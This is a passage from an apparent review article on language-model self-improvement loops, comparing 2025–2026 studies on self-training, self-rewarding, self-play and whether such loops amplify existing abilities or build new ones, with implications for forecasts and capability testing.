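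Wrong votes do not always ruin training. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026) examines whether the errors in a batch of problems share a common component. If the errors push the model in unrelated directions, they can largely cancel, and training may go much as it would with true answers. But a majority vote can add useful information only if it is more accurate than a single answer. In Schröder's experiment, the original model scored 8.1% by majority vote over four samples, no better than the 8.3% it scored with one answer.

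Training a model on its own output without checking correctness can make it steadily worse. In *Demystifying Mixed Outcomes of Self-Training*, Nakamura, Kiyomaru and colleagues (2026) repeatedly trained two OLMo-2 models on a billion tokens of their own text. After three rounds with text generated from an empty prompt, the average benchmark score fell from 59.9% to 58.6% for the 7B model and from 65.3% to 63.6% for the 13B model. The researchers suspect that successful self-improvement depends on human-designed methods, such as careful prompts and filters. Their result applies only indirectly to expert iteration because the models generated general text rather than solutions to problems.

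### Can repetition make up for a weak start?

Fu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Self-Rewarding Works*, prove a more hopeful result. As in Huang and colleagues' analysis of sharpening, the reward for a response is the model's own log-probability, but here the current model supplies it afresh in every round. The measure of a weak start is also the same, the average of one over the probability of the starting model's favourite response, now written $\kappa_0$. An undecided model spreads its probability over many responses, so its $\kappa_0$ is large. After $T$ rounds with $n$ examples each, the share of prompts on which the model gives its favourite response a probability of $1-\delta$ or less is at most on the order of

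$$\frac{1}{\gamma\delta}\left(\frac{1}{\sqrt{nc}} + r^{\,T-1}\sqrt{\frac{\kappa_0}{n}}\right), \qquad r = \frac{1}{\sqrt{1+\sqrt{nc}}}.$$

The second term in the brackets shrinks exponentially with the number of rounds, so the influence of a poor start fades. It fades faster in large rounds. With $c = 0.01$, each round divides the term by about 3.3 if $n$ is 10,000, but by only 1.3 if $n$ is 40.

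The assumptions weaken this result considerably. On every prompt and in every round, the most likely response must have a probability of at least $c$ and must lead the second most likely by a fixed margin, $\gamma$. The set of candidate models must also contain the ideal result of an update. The requirement on $c$ also applies to the starting model, so $\kappa_0$ cannot exceed $1/c$. The term that shrinks over the rounds is therefore never larger than the permanent term, and extra rounds can at best halve the bound. If the starting model gives even its most likely response a very low probability, $c$ must be small, which makes the permanent term large.

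The guarantee also concerns only the model's confidence, so a model that gives the same wrong answer every time satisfies it fully. The theorem can explain how a loop becomes stable after an uncertain start, but it gives no reason to expect a model to acquire a skill it lacks.

*Theoretical Modeling of Large Language Model Self-Improvement Training Dynamics Through Solver-Verifier Gap* (Sun, Liang and colleagues, 2025) assumes that the gap between a model's ordinary responses and the ones it selects as best drives improvement. As the gap closes, progress slows exponentially towards a limit that depends on how good both kinds of response were at the start. The paper's measure of ability is based on the model's confidence. It finds that a limited amount of outside data helps about equally whenever developers add it, but this assumes that the model can already improve by itself, and a model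 that can't will need the data at the beginning.

### Amplification or new skill

Researchers disagree about what these loops can achieve once they are running. Some think the loops only amplify abilities the model gained in pretraining. Others think a growing supply of checked problems can take a model well beyond its starting point.

Tests that allow many attempts per problem provide some of the best evidence for amplification. *What Broke & Why* (2026), Verma's guide to training failures, reports that reinforcement learning raised a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model's pass@1 on mathematics problems by 2.1 points, but that the original model solved more problems than the trained one when each had 64 attempts. This was a single training run, but Qi and colleagues also found that self-judging left pass@32 largely unchanged. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) cites work that came close to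 GRPO's results on one mathematics benchmark without any training, by sampling in a way that favours responses to which the original model already assigns high probability.

Letting a model reason before it answers can also reveal abilities that a direct test misses. Sick, Hoyer and colleagues (2026), in *On-Policy Self-Training*, gave a small Gemma 4 model only topic names, and it wrote and filtered its own questions and answers. Training on these raised its accuracy on MMLU, a broad knowledge test, from 37.5% to 47.7% when it answered directly. But the original model already scored 69.9% when it could reason first, and self-training raised that only to 71.1%. Sick and colleagues conclude that their method "can only amplify existing knowledge". The gains were not confined to direct answers, though, since the model's accuracy with reasoning rose by 8.2 points on GSM8K.

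Schröder's results follow the same pattern. Self-training doubled accuracy on direct predictions to 16.7%, but the original model got at least 47.3% when it could reason. The training may have taught the model to do some of this reasoning without writing it out.

*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) reports that training on a curriculum of problems can raise pass@k above the original model's level, even with many attempts. A model could in principle keep writing its own curriculum indefinitely, but the problems have to remain useful.

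*Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance* (Bailey, Wen and colleagues, 2026) ran such a loop for about 200 rounds on 3,323 problems in Lean. For each unsolved problem, one copy of a 7-billion-parameter model wrote a related, easier one. A second copy tried to prove both, and Lean checked the proofs. A third copy scored each new problem for its relevance and clarity. Without those scores, the first copy drifted towards long, convoluted statements, and more than 80% of them ended in a list of alternatives joined by "or".

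The full method passed the projected ceiling of ordinary reinforcement learning in fewer than 80 rounds, and its own projected ceiling was 7% higher. This comparison is relevant to expert iteration because the reinforcement learning baseline trained only on correct proofs, and only for problems the model solved in at most half its attempts. A version of expert iteration was a close second among the baselines.

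After 200 rounds, the model had also solved more of the problems than a related 671-billion-parameter model solved with four attempts at each. The comparison is uneven because the small model had made 6.3 million attempts by then, and its total included every problem it had solved along the way. The loop also started with much more than a small seed. The model had already been trained extensively on Lean proofs, a stronger model wrote 2,048 examples to teach it the scoring format, and people refined the scoring instructions after reading the generated problems. The experiment is good evidence that new checked problems can keep a strong model improving on a fixed set of targets, but it doesn't show how to get a weak model started.

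The two views are partly compatible. Most of the evidence for amplification comes from loops with a fixed pool of problems or no outside verifier, while the evidence for further progress comes from loops that keep adding problems and checking the answers. Researchers also disagree about what counts as "new". A test with 64 attempts will usually miss a skill that the model shows only once in a million tries. If training raises that rate to 10%, one researcher may call the skill new and another may call it amplified, but the improvement matters a great deal to anyone using the model.

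### What better base models would change

If loops only amplify what the base model can already do, their results should improve mainly because pretraining improves. A trained model would rarely solve problems that its base model could not solve with many attempts and time to reason, and each loop would still stop after a few rounds. If a growing supply of problems takes models further, two models with different starting points should end up closer together, as long as both can get started. The number of problems solved with many attempts should also keep rising as developers add more checked problems.

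Both views predict that a stronger model will need a smaller seed. Suppose a solution takes ten steps, and a model that has seen the demonstrations gets each step right half the time. It completes about one solution in a thousand, so eight attempts at each of 40 problems produce no accepted examples in 73% of runs. A stronger model that gets each step right 80% of the time completes about 11% of its attempts. The same demonstrations and problems then yield about 34 accepted examples, covering 24 different problems.

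A successor may also be better at judging its own answers, as the larger models were in both sets of experiments. But a newer model isn't always a better starting point, as the robot experiments showed, and a stronger one may have less room to improve. On the logic puzzles, the 12-billion-parameter model gained 3.6 points from its own judgments, while the 4-billion-parameter model gained 9.7.

Even if a later model succeeded with the same few dozen examples, researchers would therefore still have to compare it with its own base model to settle the dispute. They would have to test both models on new problems, giving each many attempts and the same time to reason.

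### Forecasts and capability tests

Some forecasts of AI-led AI research assume that better models will produce still better models at an increasing rate. Schröder separates three claims that people often combine when they talk about recursive self-improvement. The first is that each model helps produce the next one's training data. The second is that this works better than collecting the same amount of data from the original model. The third is that the rate of improvement increases. The Lua experiment showed the first, was inconclusive about the second and did not demonstrate the third.

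We cannot predict what larger systems will do from a 4-billion-parameter model trained for three rounds on one task. AI-led research could also improve the parts of a self-improvement loop that people now provide. In the late-2026 experiments, people still chose the topics for Sick and colleagues' model and built the interpreter that checked Schröder's programs. A system that could build reliable verifiers for new subjects would remove a more serious limit than a shortage of seed examples.

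Forecasters should be cautious about extrapolating from short trends. A loop that fails with today's model may work with the next one, because a moderate increase in accuracy per step can raise the number of accepted examples a hundredfold. But a large gain in the first round does not guarantee further gains, since many loops stall after two or three rounds.

The same results affect how developers test for capabilities, including dangerous ones. A low score on single, direct answers can greatly understate what a model can do, as the difference between 8.3% and at least 47.3% on the same Lua exam shows. Testers can learn more by letting the model reason, sampling many attempts, and fine-tuning it on a few dozen examples before testing it again. If the model still fails, that is stronger evidence that it lacks the skill, but testers should not assume the same of its successor.

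He et al. propose another test, which counts how many steps a model can train on its own signals before its performance collapses. Models that last longer tend to gain more from reinforcement learning with true answers, so developers could estimate that gain without running the full training.
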